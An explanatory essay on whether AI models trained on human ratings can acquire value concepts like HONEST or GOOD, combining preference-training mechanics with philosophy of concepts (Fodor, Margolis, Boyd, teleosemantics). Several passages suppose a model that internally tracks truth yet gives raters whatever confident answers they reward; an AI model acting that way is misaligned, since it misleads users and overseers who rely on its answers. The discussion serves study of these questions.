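# Whether AI models can acquire value concepts by tracking human approval or preference

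## What approval training is and what the question asks

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, programs that produce text one word fragment at a time. Developers train them first on large amounts of text and then partly on approval signals, which are records of what people approve of, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether a model can acquire concepts such as HONEST, CRUEL or GOOD from these signals, or only a concept of what people approve of.

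In a hypothetical case, a user asks in which year a treaty took effect. One answer states the wrong year without hedging, and the other gives the right year but admits some doubt. The rater doesn't know the date and picks the first answer because it sounds like it was written by someone who does. The developers then train the model on that choice and many thousands of others. The model may have learned to recognise true answers, in which case this label is a bad example among mostly good ones. It may instead have learned to recognise answers that people like this rater pick, or just answers that don't admit doubt.

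Raters do make choices of this kind, though the tendency is narrower than the case suggests. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of answers and found that annotators preferred the more assertive ones and gave too little weight to factual errors in their overall scores. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined preference datasets for phrases that strengthen or weaken a claim. Raters there chose plain text 9% more often than strengthened text, but they also marked down hedging. The two results are consistent if annotators in the earlier experiment were mostly reacting against the timid answers. Raters sometimes prefer a hedged answer, as in an example that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on the answers of many models. Asked who the South African president is, one model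 answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. Raters therefore tend to dislike hedging, but individual labels can go either way.

### From predicting text to pleasing raters

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Nobody rates the model's outputs at this stage, but the text is full of people calling one another honest or cruel and arguing over whether they deserve it. The model is therefore trained on evaluative language long before it is trained on human ratings.

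Developers usually then fine-tune the model on example answers that people have written. Preference training comes next. In the form OpenAI described for its InstructGPT models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the model writes two or more answers to the same question and a person chooses between them. Choosing takes less effort than writing an example answer. It also suits qualities such as politeness, tone or harmlessness, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, have no single correct answer to copy. Approval training therefore has most of its effect where evaluative concepts matter.

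The choices go into a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people prefer. Developers often build it from a pretrained language model by taking off the final layer, which predicts words, and putting in its place a component that outputs one number, the reward r. To connect these numbers with the raters' choices they commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

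Let A be the flat wrong answer about the treaty and B the hesitant right one. Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.5 and B at 1.0. A's score minus B's is -0.5, so the formula gives a probability of 1/(1+exp(0.5)), about 0.38, that a rater prefers A. The rater did prefer A, so training raises A's score and lowers B's to make that choice more probable. If the scores reach 1.4 and -0.1, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82. The truth of the answers affects this calculation only through any influence it had on the rater. The scores also have no fixed zero point, because adding ten to both would leave the probability unchanged. This is one of several limits on what preference data determine.

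In the last step, developers train the policy (the assistant, viewed as a mapping from inputs to outputs) to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the "reference" model, because a policy that drifts too far tends to produce answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly. According to Liu and colleagues, the ideal solution makes the new probability of an answer proportional to its old probability times exp(r/τ), where r is the reward model's score and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

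Suppose the reference model gives the flat answer 40% of the time and the hesitant one 60%. With a reward difference of 1.5 and τ = 1, training multiplies the odds of the flat answer by exp(1.5), or about 4.5, so the model gives it roughly 75% of the time. With τ = 0.5, that rises to 93%. In this idealised form, preference training changes only how often the model gives answers it could already produce. The model could still form new concepts internally, but this is a reason not to attribute everything a trained assistant can do to the raters.

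### Variants, and what laboratories report in 2026

Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model. The solution above can be rearranged to give the reward as τ times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when one compares two answers to the same question. Developers can therefore put the probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy directly on the pairs, with the rater's choice still serving as the signal. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls the method a standard alternative for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

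When training uses feedback from AI raters, a model judges the answers in place of a person. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model criticises and revises its own answers using a set of written principles, and this process produces training data. A principle requiring honesty is of little use unless something in the model already corresponds to the word "honest". The method therefore relies on the understanding of value concepts that the model gained in earlier training, however good or bad that understanding is.

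Anthropic reports using a mixture of human and AI approval. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training towards the values in the company's "constitution", a long document on how Claude should behave, and mentions crowd workers who do "preference selection". Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning and adds that chats on which users give thumbs feedback may enter training. In its announcement of the constitution, Anthropic explains that Claude uses the document to generate training data, including rankings of possible responses, so some of the approval comes from an earlier Claude model.

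The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek has moved further away from human raters. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it trains on automatic checks where a task allows them. For tasks that are hard to check, it has dropped the conventional reward model trained on extensive human labels. Instead, the model being trained grades answers itself using written rubrics, and the same reinforcement learning improves its grading. This requires only a small set of human annotations.

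OpenAI discloses less. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists user interactions, synthetic data and material made by experienced professionals, and its *Safety overview* (2026) attributes improved alignment partly to "grading during reinforcement learning". OpenAI doesn't state in either document who or what does the grading.

The textbook description, in which a person picks an answer and the model adapts to that choice, covers only part of how developers train current assistants. It is still the clearest setting for studying what a model can learn from approval. But a result about a model trained only on human choices may not hold for one whose training also used a rubric and another model.

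### Properties, concepts and signals

Much of the technical literature overlooks the difference between what people prefer and what is valuable. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used "preferences" as a stand-in. Treating the two as the same leaves no room to ask whether a model can acquire value concepts by tracking preferences, so the question needs a more careful vocabulary.

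A property is a way a thing can be, such as ninety years old, hot or cruel. A concept is a representation, in a mind or a model, that stands for a property. Concepts are written in capitals, so CRUEL is the concept someone uses when judging an act to be cruel. A thing can have a property even if nobody has the concept for it, just as an oak can be ninety years old even if nobody has the concept AGE. CRUEL, HONEST and GOOD are value concepts because they stand for evaluative properties. An approval concept stands for the property of being approved of by certain people, whatever their reasons.

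A signal is something a learner can observe and use to judge a target property that is harder to observe. For example, a forester counts a tree's rings to find its age. In preference training, the signal is the rater's choice, and the target is whatever property the developers hoped that choice would indicate, such as the truth or kindness of an answer.

Tree rings are a good signal of age because the two are connected by a lawful (or "nomic") link. In a seasonal climate, a tree grows quickly for part of the year and slowly for the rest, and this cycle produces a ring each year. That is why the forester can say that the oak would have had ten more rings if it had stood for ten more years. A coincidence doesn't support that kind of claim. If every oak in some park happens to have a green label and to be over ninety, it doesn't follow that a sapling would be over ninety if it had a green label.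 Lawful links can still fail in unusual conditions. For example, a tree may not form a ring during a severe drought, and a cracked thermometer doesn't give a useful reading.

Using a good signal of something does not by itself give the user a concept of that thing. Suppose a child has the job of shouting when the mercury in a thermometer passes a red line. On ordinary days the child and a nurse raise the alarm at the same moments, yet the child may be thinking only about mercury. The difference between them shows when the thermometer breaks, because the nurse then looks for another way to take the temperature. It is difficult to say exactly what makes the nurse's concept a concept of temperature, and Jerry Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence is one attempt.

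Statisticians often treat mistakes in human approval ratings as noise around an underlying score. Noise averages out as labels accumulate, but a bias that raters share does not. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists several biases that may affect raters, such as preferring longer answers or answers that match their own beliefs. If most raters dislike hedging, more labels will train the reward model to score hedged answers lower more consistently.

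Concepts may also have constituents, which are simpler concepts that a thinker can combine to build them. BACHELOR is the usual example, because someone who has UNMARRIED and MAN can build it without ever meeting a bachelor. An approval concept looks easy to build this way, from something like APPROVE and PERSON. It is much less clear whether GOOD or CRUEL can be built from simpler concepts, and the answer affects what a learner could build from approval alone.

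### Three questions that often run together

Does the model represent the target property? If so, did approval training produce that representation? Does the representation govern what the model does? People who argue over whether AI models "understand" honesty often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the others.

A language model could pass the test of representation but fail the test of control, much like a dishonest car dealer who knows that a gearbox is failing and tells the customer that it runs beautifully. The dealer must have the concept TRUE to avoid the truth so precisely. He had that concept as a child, so he did not get it from his customers' approval, but he now says whatever will win that approval. Similarly, a model might internally distinguish true statements from false ones while giving whatever answers raters reward.

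Developers usually build the reward model from a pretrained model, so a value concept found in it may have come from pretraining rather than from the preference data. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the pretrained network turns each answer into a list of numbers (4,096 of them for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the preference data determine only the weight of each number. If some combination of these numbers already corresponds to truth, it came from pretraining, and the preference data can at most make the reward depend on it. In practice, developers adjust the whole network during this training, so new representations can also form, and only comparing the model before and after can show whether they did.

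Changes in a model's behaviour are weak evidence about what it represents or where those representations came from. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that models trained on human feedback produce more phrases expressing certainty than uncertainty, whereas base models and models with only instruction training do the reverse. Preference training evidently changed how these models talk, but the counts can't establish whether the models know less about their own uncertainty or have stopped expressing what they know.

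### What the model might end up with

One candidate is a value concept, such as honesty itself. A model that learned this concept would treat the label on the treaty answer as an error by a rater who was usually right. Another candidate is an approval concept, which represents what certain people will endorse, and the label is good evidence of that. The third candidate is a mixture of surface cues, such as length, layout and the absence of "I think", which together predict the labels without representing honesty or approval.

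Cues of this sort affect some reward models. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended confidence scores to answers in a benchmark where one answer in each pair was known to be better. Reward models preferred the worse answer substantially more often when it carried the high score, even though the score cannot improve the answer. But a model can respond to a cue and still have the relevant concept, just as someone marking an essay can be swayed by good handwriting and still know what makes an essay good.

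On most everyday questions the three candidates lead to the same behaviour, because true answers, approved answers and confident-sounding answers are often the same. They would differ if historians who knew the treaty's date replaced the original rater. A model guided by a value concept would favour the right year for both the historians and the original rater. A model with an approval concept would give the historians the right year and the original rater the confident wrong one, provided it could tell who was judging. A model relying on surface cues would still prefer the confident answer, whoever was reading. The same model might also learn different things for different properties, such as a concept of truth but only a few verbal habits for kindness.

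## Whether following a signal can give a thinker the concept of what it indicates

People often come to think about a property by following a signal of it. A medical student learns about blood pressure from a gauge, and she comes to think about the patient's blood pressure rather than the reading. Ratings give a model information about honesty and cruelty only through raters' judgments, but it does not follow that the model could learn only a concept of approval from them.

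The argument that a learner can acquire the concept of a property by following a signal that indicates it draws on information-based semantics, a family of theories on which a concept's meaning depends on lawful links between the concept and the world. *How to Acquire a Concept* (Margolis, 1998) sets out the version developed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor and uses it to explain how people could learn concepts from experience. The argument assumes that the signal has a lawful link to the property, and whether human approval has such a link to value is a separate question.

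### Concepts without constituents

On most psychological theories, a concept depends on its relations to other concepts. On the classical theory, those other concepts are its constituents, as UNMARRIED and MAN are constituents of BACHELOR. On the prototype theory, a concept consists of features that its instances tend to have, so BIRD might include FLIES even though penguins don't fly. If GOOD worked either way, a learner could acquire it only by putting together the right constituents. APPROVE and PERSON alone would hardly be enough, and philosophers have never agreed on what the right constituents are.

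According to information-based semantics, a concept can have meaning without having other concepts as parts. CAT means the property of being a cat because a law connects cats with occurrences of CAT in the thinker's mind, so that she thinks CAT when she sees a cat in decent light. Her beliefs about cats are not part of the concept's meaning. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Fodor sees no reason to think that even BACHELOR has UNMARRIED as a part.

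A lawful link between a concept and a thing isn't enough to make the concept mean that thing, because concepts have lawful links to the wrong things too. In Margolis's example, a crumpled bag looks like a cat at night from a certain angle. Anyone who sees it from there will think CAT, so under those conditions the bag causes CAT as reliably as a cat does. If reliable causes fixed meaning, CAT would mean cat-or-crumpled-bag, and someone who took the bag for a cat wouldn't be mistaken. Thoughts raise the same problem. If thinking about fur always makes someone think about cats, her CAT thoughts carry information about her fur thoughts, but CAT still doesn't mean fur thoughts.

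Fodor deals with both cases by adding a condition. As Margolis states them, the two requirements are:

1. A concept has a lawful relation to the property it expresses.
2. Any other lawful relation the concept has is asymmetrically dependent on that one.

The second condition concerns what would happen if each link failed. If cats stopped making the thinker think CAT, crumpled bags would stop too, because a bag has this effect only by looking like a cat. If bags stopped having the effect, perhaps because she bought better glasses, cats would still have it. Because the bag link depends on the cat link and not the other way round, CAT means cat, and applying it to the bag is an error.

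Margolis compares concepts to files, each with a label and notes. The file for CAT might contain notes about fur, whiskers and an aunt's allergy. On most theories, the notes determine the label. On Fodor's theory, the label depends on what the file is connected to outside the filing system, so two people can keep different notes, some of them false, under the same label. If that is right, a model could have incomplete and odd beliefs about honesty and still have the concept HONEST. It could also store many correct statements about honesty in a file that is actually connected to approval.

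### What keeps the link in place

Something has to maintain a link of this kind. Protons don't act on the mind the way bright light acts on the pupil, so a person who thinks PROTON when protons are present must have some means of doing so, which Margolis calls a sustaining mechanism. For a physicist, it is a theory that she uses to infer from experimental readings that protons are present.

People without a theory can rely on others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he could still talk about elms because botanists can tell them apart. A deference-based mechanism requires only that the thinker know something superficial, such as that English speakers call these trees "elms", and be ready to rely on someone who can identify them.

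An appearance-based mechanism (Margolis calls it "syndrome-based") requires neither a theory nor an expert. Someone may recognize cats by their shape, their walk and the noises they make. But a skunk can be made up to look like a cat, and a person who applied CAT to anything that looked like one, whatever else she learned about it, would have a concept of that appearance rather than of cats. Margolis therefore adds what psychologists call essentialism, the belief that some hidden property makes a thing a cat and also causes its appearance. A person with this belief stops applying CAT to a disguised skunk when she learns what it is. Her disposition to do so makes the link from disguised skunks to CAT depend on the link from cats to CAT.

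Margolis uses this to explain how a child could learn the concept BEE. The child sees some bees, notices their shape and movement, and stores these features with a new mental symbol. She assumes that other things are of the same kind if they share whatever hidden property causes the features. The symbol now has a lawful link to bees, so it is the concept BEE. The child didn't need BEE or any of its constituents beforehand, though she did need the general assumption that something hidden causes the features she notices.

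Some evidence suggests that young children bring assumptions of this sort to new words. Margolis describes an experiment by Ellen Markman and Jean Hutchinson in which two- and three-year-olds saw a picture, such as a tennis shoe, and then chose between two others, such as a high-heeled shoe and a foot. When the experimenter asked for another one that was the same, the children picked the item of the same kind no more often than chance. When she called the first picture "a kind of dax" and asked for another dax, they picked it 83% of the time on average. Hearing a name evidently led the children to look for something of the same kind.

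Margolis restricts his main model to natural kinds such as bees and gold, and it isn't obvious that CRUEL works the same way, since cruel acts don't share a hidden chemistry. He also suggests that deference could help explain how a child acquires almost any concept that has a word, even if she at first treats her caregivers as the experts. This part of his account is more promising for value concepts.

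Fodor thinks deferring to an expert is like using an instrument. In a passage from *The Elm and the Expert* (1994) that Margolis quotes, he argues that people can tell elms from beeches by asking a botanist, just as they can tell acids from bases by dipping litmus paper. In both cases they replace a hard question with an easier one that reliably has the same answer. A rater's thumbs-up could then be another instrument, and someone who consulted raters to find out which answers were honest would be thinking about honesty.

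However, Fodor describes a person who sets up the test intending to form true beliefs about whether the sample is an acid. Someone with that intention already has the concept ACID. The passage explains how a person can keep track of acids without knowing any chemistry, but not how a learner with only the strips of paper could acquire the concept. Margolis's account of learning suggests that the learner might begin with a more modest thought, such as "whatever it is in these liquids that usually turns the paper red", and attach a new symbol to that. This thought would be enough to get her started, but a learner could also use the strips successfully without ever having such a thought.

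### What happens when someone dyes the paper

Two learners each have a supply of blue litmus paper, which acid turns red. One has a fixed application rule, which is to apply ACID whenever the paper comes out red, whatever else she learns. The other treats red paper as fallible evidence about the liquid. They test samples with good paper for a year and agree every time, and then someone dyes a batch of the paper red.

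| Situation | Learner with a fixed application rule | Learner who treats the paper as fallible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vinegar, good paper | Applies ACID | Applies ACID |
| Tap water, dyed paper, and she doesn't know about the dye | Applies ACID | Applies ACID |
| Tap water, dyed paper, and she finds out about the dye | Still applies ACID | Withdraws ACID and looks for good paper |
| Vinegar, spoiled paper that stays blue, and she knows it is spoiled | Doesn't apply ACID | Tries something else, such as adding baking soda, and applies ACID when it fizzes |
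| Vinegar, no paper left | Has no way to apply ACID | Tries the baking soda |

As long as neither learner knows about the dye, both call tap water an acid, and the second learner is wrong. They respond differently only when they can find out that the paper is unreliable or can test the liquid in another way. This matters for any dissociation test, which changes the signal while the target property stays fixed, or the reverse. If the learner has no access to the target except through the signal, a mistake gives the experimenter very little evidence about which concept the learner has.

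Fodor's conditions give different results for the two learners. If acid no longer turned litmus red, red paper would still make the learner with the fixed rule apply the concept, but acid wouldn't. If red paper no longer made her apply it, acid wouldn't either, since acid affects her only through the paper. Acid's effect on her therefore depends on red paper's effect, but not the reverse, so her "ACID" means something like red paper.

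The second learner's use of the paper, by contrast, depends on its connection with acid, and her concept means acid. If she discovered that redness had nothing to do with acid, she would ignore the paper and keep using the baking soda. If she lost interest in acid altogether, she would have no reason to apply the concept to samples that turned the paper red.

Sometimes the answer is neither. If someone shone a red lamp on blue paper, the first learner might apply her concept to that too. The paper would then matter to her only because it looked red, and the concept would mean a red look. The chain from an answer's honesty to a trained model has more links, including the rater's opinion, the recorded choice and the reward model's score. A learner with a fixed rule could acquire a concept of any of these. A concept can also have two independent links. Margolis mentions JADE, which people apply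 to two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A learner with separate fixed rules for paper and for fizzing might have a concept that covered both.

A defender of the first learner could argue that her response to the paper does depend on acid, since her teacher gave her the rule because acid turns litmus red and would have given her a different one if it didn't. But this dependence lies in the teacher's reasons and doesn't affect what the learner would do now. Similarly, developers collect approval because they hope it indicates honesty and helpfulness. On Fodor's conditions, applied to the model as it now is, their hope doesn't contribute to what the model's representations mean.

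### Why correct sorting is not enough

Fodor himself denies that being able to sort things correctly amounts to having a concept. Suppose that all dogs bark and nothing else does. Someone who has the concept BARKER but not DOG can then separate dogs from everything else without a mistake. To find out which concept she is using, we would have to ask how she would sort a dog that didn't bark or a barking thing that wasn't a dog. This is the idea behind the dissociation tests that researchers now run on models.

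Fodor argues that even a complete list of answers to such questions wouldn't settle the matter. Every possible triangle is a closed three-sided figure, so no figure could reveal whether a person sorts by TRIANGLE or by CLOSED TRILATERAL. Her sorting shows that she has TRIANGLE only if she sorts according to TRIANGLE, and she can do that only if she already has it. Explaining concept possession in terms of sorting is therefore circular. Fodor prefers to say that having DOG just is being able to think about dogs as such. Thinking about Granny's favourite animals doesn't count, even if they are dogs.

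The triangle problem could arise for value. Some philosophers hold that being good is the same as being what fully informed and impartial people would approve of. If they are right, GOOD and the concept of that idealised approval apply to the same things in every possible case. But approval training uses the verdicts of actual raters, who are often tired or misinformed, and in many possible cases their approval would not match what is good.

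The circularity argument applies to attempts to define concept possession. Sorting can still be evidence that someone has a concept, just as a fever can be evidence of an infection without being one. Fodor accepts that what a person would do with the silent dog bears on which concept she has. The argument is more damaging to the idea that treating a signal as evidence explains how someone acquires a concept. Fodor notes that a person who sorts pains by behaviour shows that she has PAIN if she takes the behaviour to be a symptom of pain, but she must already have PAIN to take it that way. Similarly, a learner who regards red paper as a sign of acid gives good evidence that she has ACID, but this doesn't explain how she acquired it.

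Failing to sort things correctly is also weak evidence that a thinker lacks a concept. Nobody can pick out every dog, since some lived long ago and left no trace, so having the concept of a dog could require at most recognising good examples in good conditions. Fodor adds that this skill doesn't combine the way concepts do. His example is a night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight and night-fliers at night, so a person might be good at recognising both but very bad at recognising this bird. She can still think about night-flying bluebirds, because she has the concepts that make up the thought. Similarly, a model might recognise ordinary honesty and ordinary cruelty but misjudge a remark that was both honest and cruel, and the mistake wouldn't show that it lacked either concept.

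### Whether the mechanism matters

Fodor holds that it doesn't matter how a concept's link to its property is sustained, so a physicist and someone who asks physicists both have the concept PROTON. Critics have objected that the mechanism does matter, because different mechanisms respond to different features, and in some possible case one would respond when another would not. Someone whose concept responds only to the look and taste of water would apply it to a different liquid with the same look and taste, even after learning what it was, but someone who believes that water has a hidden nature would not. If these two people's concepts are linked to different properties, then referring to water requires particular psychological capacities, which Fodor denies.

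The litmus learners support the critics up to a point. They agreed on every sample for a year, but their concepts had different meanings because they handled the evidence differently. Fodor could reply that two competent people may both mean acid while using entirely different tests, such as litmus paper and baking soda. But both would give up their own test if it turned out not to indicate acid. Being willing to do so is also a psychological capacity, although a much less specific one than knowing a theory of acids.

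A thought experiment challenges the critics' view. A mad scientist implants a module in a woman's brain that makes her apply a concept as the experts do, once she has heard how they use it. She doesn't intend to defer to anyone, has no beliefs about experts, and doesn't understand why she behaves as she does. If the module gives her the same link to the property that an ordinary deferring speaker has, then that link doesn't require such intentions or beliefs. The case closely resembles preference training, which adjusts a model's parameters until its outputs suit the raters, without requiring the model to regard the raters as judges of anything.

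One answer is that the module doesn't do what people do when they defer. Experts disagree, so a person who relies on them has to consider which are reliable. A module that copies whatever some unspecified experts say can't do this, so it doesn't sustain the same link. The other answer supposes that the scientist builds a better module that produces behaviour equivalent to human deference in every respect. In that case there is no good reason to deny that the woman defers.

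If the second answer is right, it doesn't matter where a mechanism came from, and training could produce one as well as upbringing. To tell whether it had, one would have to look at how the model treats its sources. If the model defers to a reliable judge, that judge's views will change its answers to other people. In the treaty case, a model that deferred to the historians about the date would also rely on their judgment when answering the original rater. Distinguishing between raters isn't enough to show deference, since a model with an approval concept would do that too.

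### Being answerable to a standard

Another account of concept possession starts from the fact that people constantly use concepts they only half understand. A small child may call every telling-off cruel. When her older sister explains that their father was strict but not cruel, the child accepts that she was wrong about him, rather than saying she was using a different concept. On this view she had CRUEL all along, because her use of it was answerable to a standard she hadn't fully grasped. Putnam's use of "elm" is similar, and Margolis, citing the philosopher Tyler Burge, suspects that nearly all concepts allow this kind of deference.

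Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply a related tradition, externalism, to language models. Externalists argue that a speaker's words refer to things because she stands in the right relation to those things, not because of her beliefs about them, her experience of them or her abilities with them. If so, the lack of experience that people most often hold against language models might not prevent their words from referring. A model could get the concept HONEST from the human speech in its pretraining text, and preference training would at most correct how the model applies it.

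It is hard to say what makes a learner answerable to a standard. A chemist can mark the fixed-rule learner wrong when she calls tap water an acid, but he can also mark a thermometer wrong, so something about the learner has to make the mistake hers. An obvious candidate is that she accepts correction, as the child did with her sister. A trained model changes when its labels change, but so would a model that tracked only approval. It would help to know whether the model responds differently to "we liked that answer, but it was false" and "we no longer like that answer". A learner with only a concept of approval would take the first to mean that the answer succeeded.

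Fodor's account of concepts does not appeal to standards. He points out that Swann, in Proust's novel, couldn't stop thinking about Odette, and that this is a fact about Swann which involves no norm of correct thinking. On his theory, a thinker can be wrong about cats because some links between her concept and the world depend on others, whether or not she ever accepts correction. His view and the view that concepts require standards would often agree in practice, but they differ over why it matters that a thinker is disposed to withdraw a concept on learning of a fake. For Fodor, this disposition is part of what keeps the right link in place, while the other view treats it as a sign that she takes herself to be answerable to something.

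### Content from what training selected

Unlike Fodor's conditions, another theory of content makes a learner's history important. Hearts exist today because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping blood, so pumping blood is their function. A diseased heart that pumps badly still has this function. Many philosophers treat representations similarly. Evolution selected some neurons in the visual cortex because they responded to edges. If one of them fires when there is no edge, it malfunctions, and the animal misrepresents what is in front of it.

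If the learner with the fixed rule about litmus had a teacher who reinforced the rule because red paper went with acid, that history gives her response to red paper the function of indicating acid. She then makes a real mistake when she calls tap water acid because the paper was dyed red. On Fodor's conditions, she makes no mistake, because she correctly identified red paper.

Coelho Mollo and Millière use this approach in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) to argue that the internal states of language models can represent things in the world. In the published version (2026), they require that such a state have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They don't claim that language models understand language or have any conception of truth. But HONEST, in the sense of an internal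 representation that stands for honesty, requires only the kind of representation they argue for.

They think that models meet the first condition through text. People's writing carries information about the world they deal with, so a model trained on that writing has an indirect link to the things described. Humans rely on such links too. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still think about it.

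The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text. When they first circulated the paper in 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasized reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have since argued that prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model that predicts legal moves in a board game can develop states that track the positions on the board, because tracking them improves its predictions. Their most direct argument still concerns fine-tuning. As they put it in a Brains Blog post, developers fine-tune models for qualities such as factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. Internal states that help produce true answers survive this training because of the information they carry about the world, so carrying that information becomes their function.

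One objection is that training rewards outputs based on the rater's verdict, not their accuracy. The state it selects for might therefore have the function of tracking what raters will like.

An invented example shows how closely different internal states could match raters' choices. Raters judge 100 pairs of answers, each with one true answer and one false one. On 80 pairs they know the facts and choose the true answer, which is also the more confident-sounding one in 48 cases. On the other 20 they choose whichever answer sounds more confident, and it is true half the time. An internal state that tracked truth would match their choices on 90 pairs, one that tracked how confident an answer sounds would match on 68, and one that tracked the raters' choices perfectly would match on all 100.

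Training on these choices would favour truth over confidence by a wide margin, because the raters usually know what is true. So truth plays a part in the history of selection, though it acts through the raters. But the last ten pairs reward the model for departing from the truth. To earn that reward, it would have to work out which questions the raters can't answer. If it couldn't, its best option would be to follow the truth, since the raters choose truth on 32 of the 42 pairs where it conflicts with confidence. The objection therefore gets stronger as a model gets better at predicting what its raters don't know.

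Coelho Mollo and Millière answer part of the objection by pointing out that a representation can be wrong much of the time and keep its function. An animal that hides from twenty harmless shadows for every predator still has a predator detector, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator could kill it. Similarly, a model's frequent falsehoods wouldn't by themselves show that its internal states lack the function of tracking truth.

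The comparison with the animal works well for careless raters, because training can't select for anything that predicts random slips, but less well for a bias that raters share. The animal gains nothing by hiding from a shadow, whereas a model that gives a confident false answer to a rater who likes confidence receives the full reward. The state that produced the false answer therefore did what training selected it to do. Automatic checks of the kind DeepSeek uses avoid this problem for tasks that allow them, such as calculation and programming, where the result either works or doesn't, but nobody has a comparable check for kindness.

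In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from an ordinary industrial controller, since people adjust both until they judge the results good. A defender of the selection theory could accept much of the comparison. An engineer who tunes an oven's controller may well give one of its states the function of indicating temperature, but it doesn't follow that the oven understands heat.

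The theory also allows for functions that correspond to no human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's representations may be partly "alien" because its training history and conditions for success are so unlike those of people. For example, training on the 100 pairs of answers might select for a state that tracks truth on subjects raters know about and confidence on the rest. English has no word for what that state would track, which is neither TRUE nor APPROVED.

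## Whether human approval is linked to value closely enough

Litmus paper can help someone think about acid because acid turns it red as a matter of natural law. For approval to help a model think about value in the same way, people must tend to approve of good things because they are good, or at least because of whatever makes them good. It isn't enough that most of the answers raters approved of happened to be good.

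Philosophers disagree about whether human approval is linked to value closely enough, largely because they disagree about what value is. Moral realists think that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them. On response-dependence views, value consists in how people would respond to things under suitable conditions. Expressivists think that calling something good expresses an attitude towards it rather than describing it.

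### If value helps to cause approval

A realist who wants a lawful link between value and approval has to deal with an argument from the philosopher G. E. Moore. Moore held that whatever definition of "good" someone offers, a competent speaker can still sensibly ask whether the things that fit it are good. If "good" meant "what we want to want", asking whether the things we want to want are good would be as pointless as asking whether bachelors are unmarried, and it plainly isn't. Moore concluded that goodness is a simple property that science can't discover. It is hard to see how such a property could cause people to approve of an AI model's response.

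In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) explains why many philosophers no longer accept this conclusion. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, and it was H2O all along. Even before anyone knew the formula, their word "water" referred to H2O because samples of H2O caused their beliefs about what they called water. "Good" might similarly refer to a natural property that nobody can yet define.

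Boyd develops this idea in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988), arguing that a term refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that property. The property then "regulates" the use of the term. These mechanisms can include ways of recognising easy cases, true beliefs that people pass on, and deference to experts. Boyd's candidate for goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy human needs, such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and the enjoyment of art. In moderation, these things support one another, and arrangements such as mutual respect and democracy help to keep the cluster together. Health is a similar property, with many parts and no sharp boundary.

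If Boyd is right, goodness helps to cause approval. For example, a woman might follow good advice about a quarrel with her sister, reconcile with her, and approve of the advice for that reason. Boyd thinks evolution and psychology both give us reason to expect that people can recognise many of their own and others' needs. A model trained on many judgments like hers would receive a signal systematically linked to value.

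Most raters judge an answer when they read it, before anyone has acted on it, so their approval depends on how they predict the advice would turn out. They may base that prediction on long experience of quarrels and reconciliations, so their approval can still be linked to value, but their errors of prediction now affect the link. On Boyd's account, such ratings could anchor a concept of goodness where raters have often seen how things turn out, as with apologies and bad news. The ratings would be much less able to anchor it for advice whose effects come late or fall on strangers.

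Bias in the ratings doesn't by itself defeat the account. Boyd discusses the doctrine of the divine right of kings, which served kings and aristocrats rather than human well-being in general. He argues that it could serve them only because talk of rights was connected often enough with people's real needs. Otherwise, calling the king's power a right would have persuaded nobody. The confident wrong answer about the treaty may be a similar case. If raters trust confidence because people who sound sure often do know, their mistake depends on a connection between confidence and knowledge that usually holds, as Fodor's condition of asymmetric dependence requires.

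On Boyd's account, "good" refers to goodness because people's use of the word tends to improve as they argue, notice consequences and correct their mistakes. A fixed collection of ratings lacks this tendency to improve. Developers can collect new ratings and retrain the model, so that it benefits from corrections people have since made. If the new labels come from another model, fewer of those corrections may reach the model being trained. Ahmed and colleagues warn that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and model judges could close off other ways of contesting values.

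Human approval may be reliably linked to value even if moral properties don't cause anything, as some philosophers doubt they do. Sayre-McCord points out that people interact causally with instances of a kind, whether gold or justice, and not with the kind itself. Someone who sees a boy kicking a dog for fun responds to the dog's pain and the boy's laughter, and if such acts are always wrong, her disapproval is reliably connected to wrongness. Williamson (2022) makes a related argument in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*, that none of the main current theories of knowledge requires a causal connection.

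### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued that accounts like Boyd's give the wrong results about meaning. They adapted Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about a planet just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes, which people there call "water", is a different chemical, XYZ. Putnam judged that their word refers to XYZ and ours to H2O, so an Earthling who says that XYZ isn't water does not contradict people there who call it "water".

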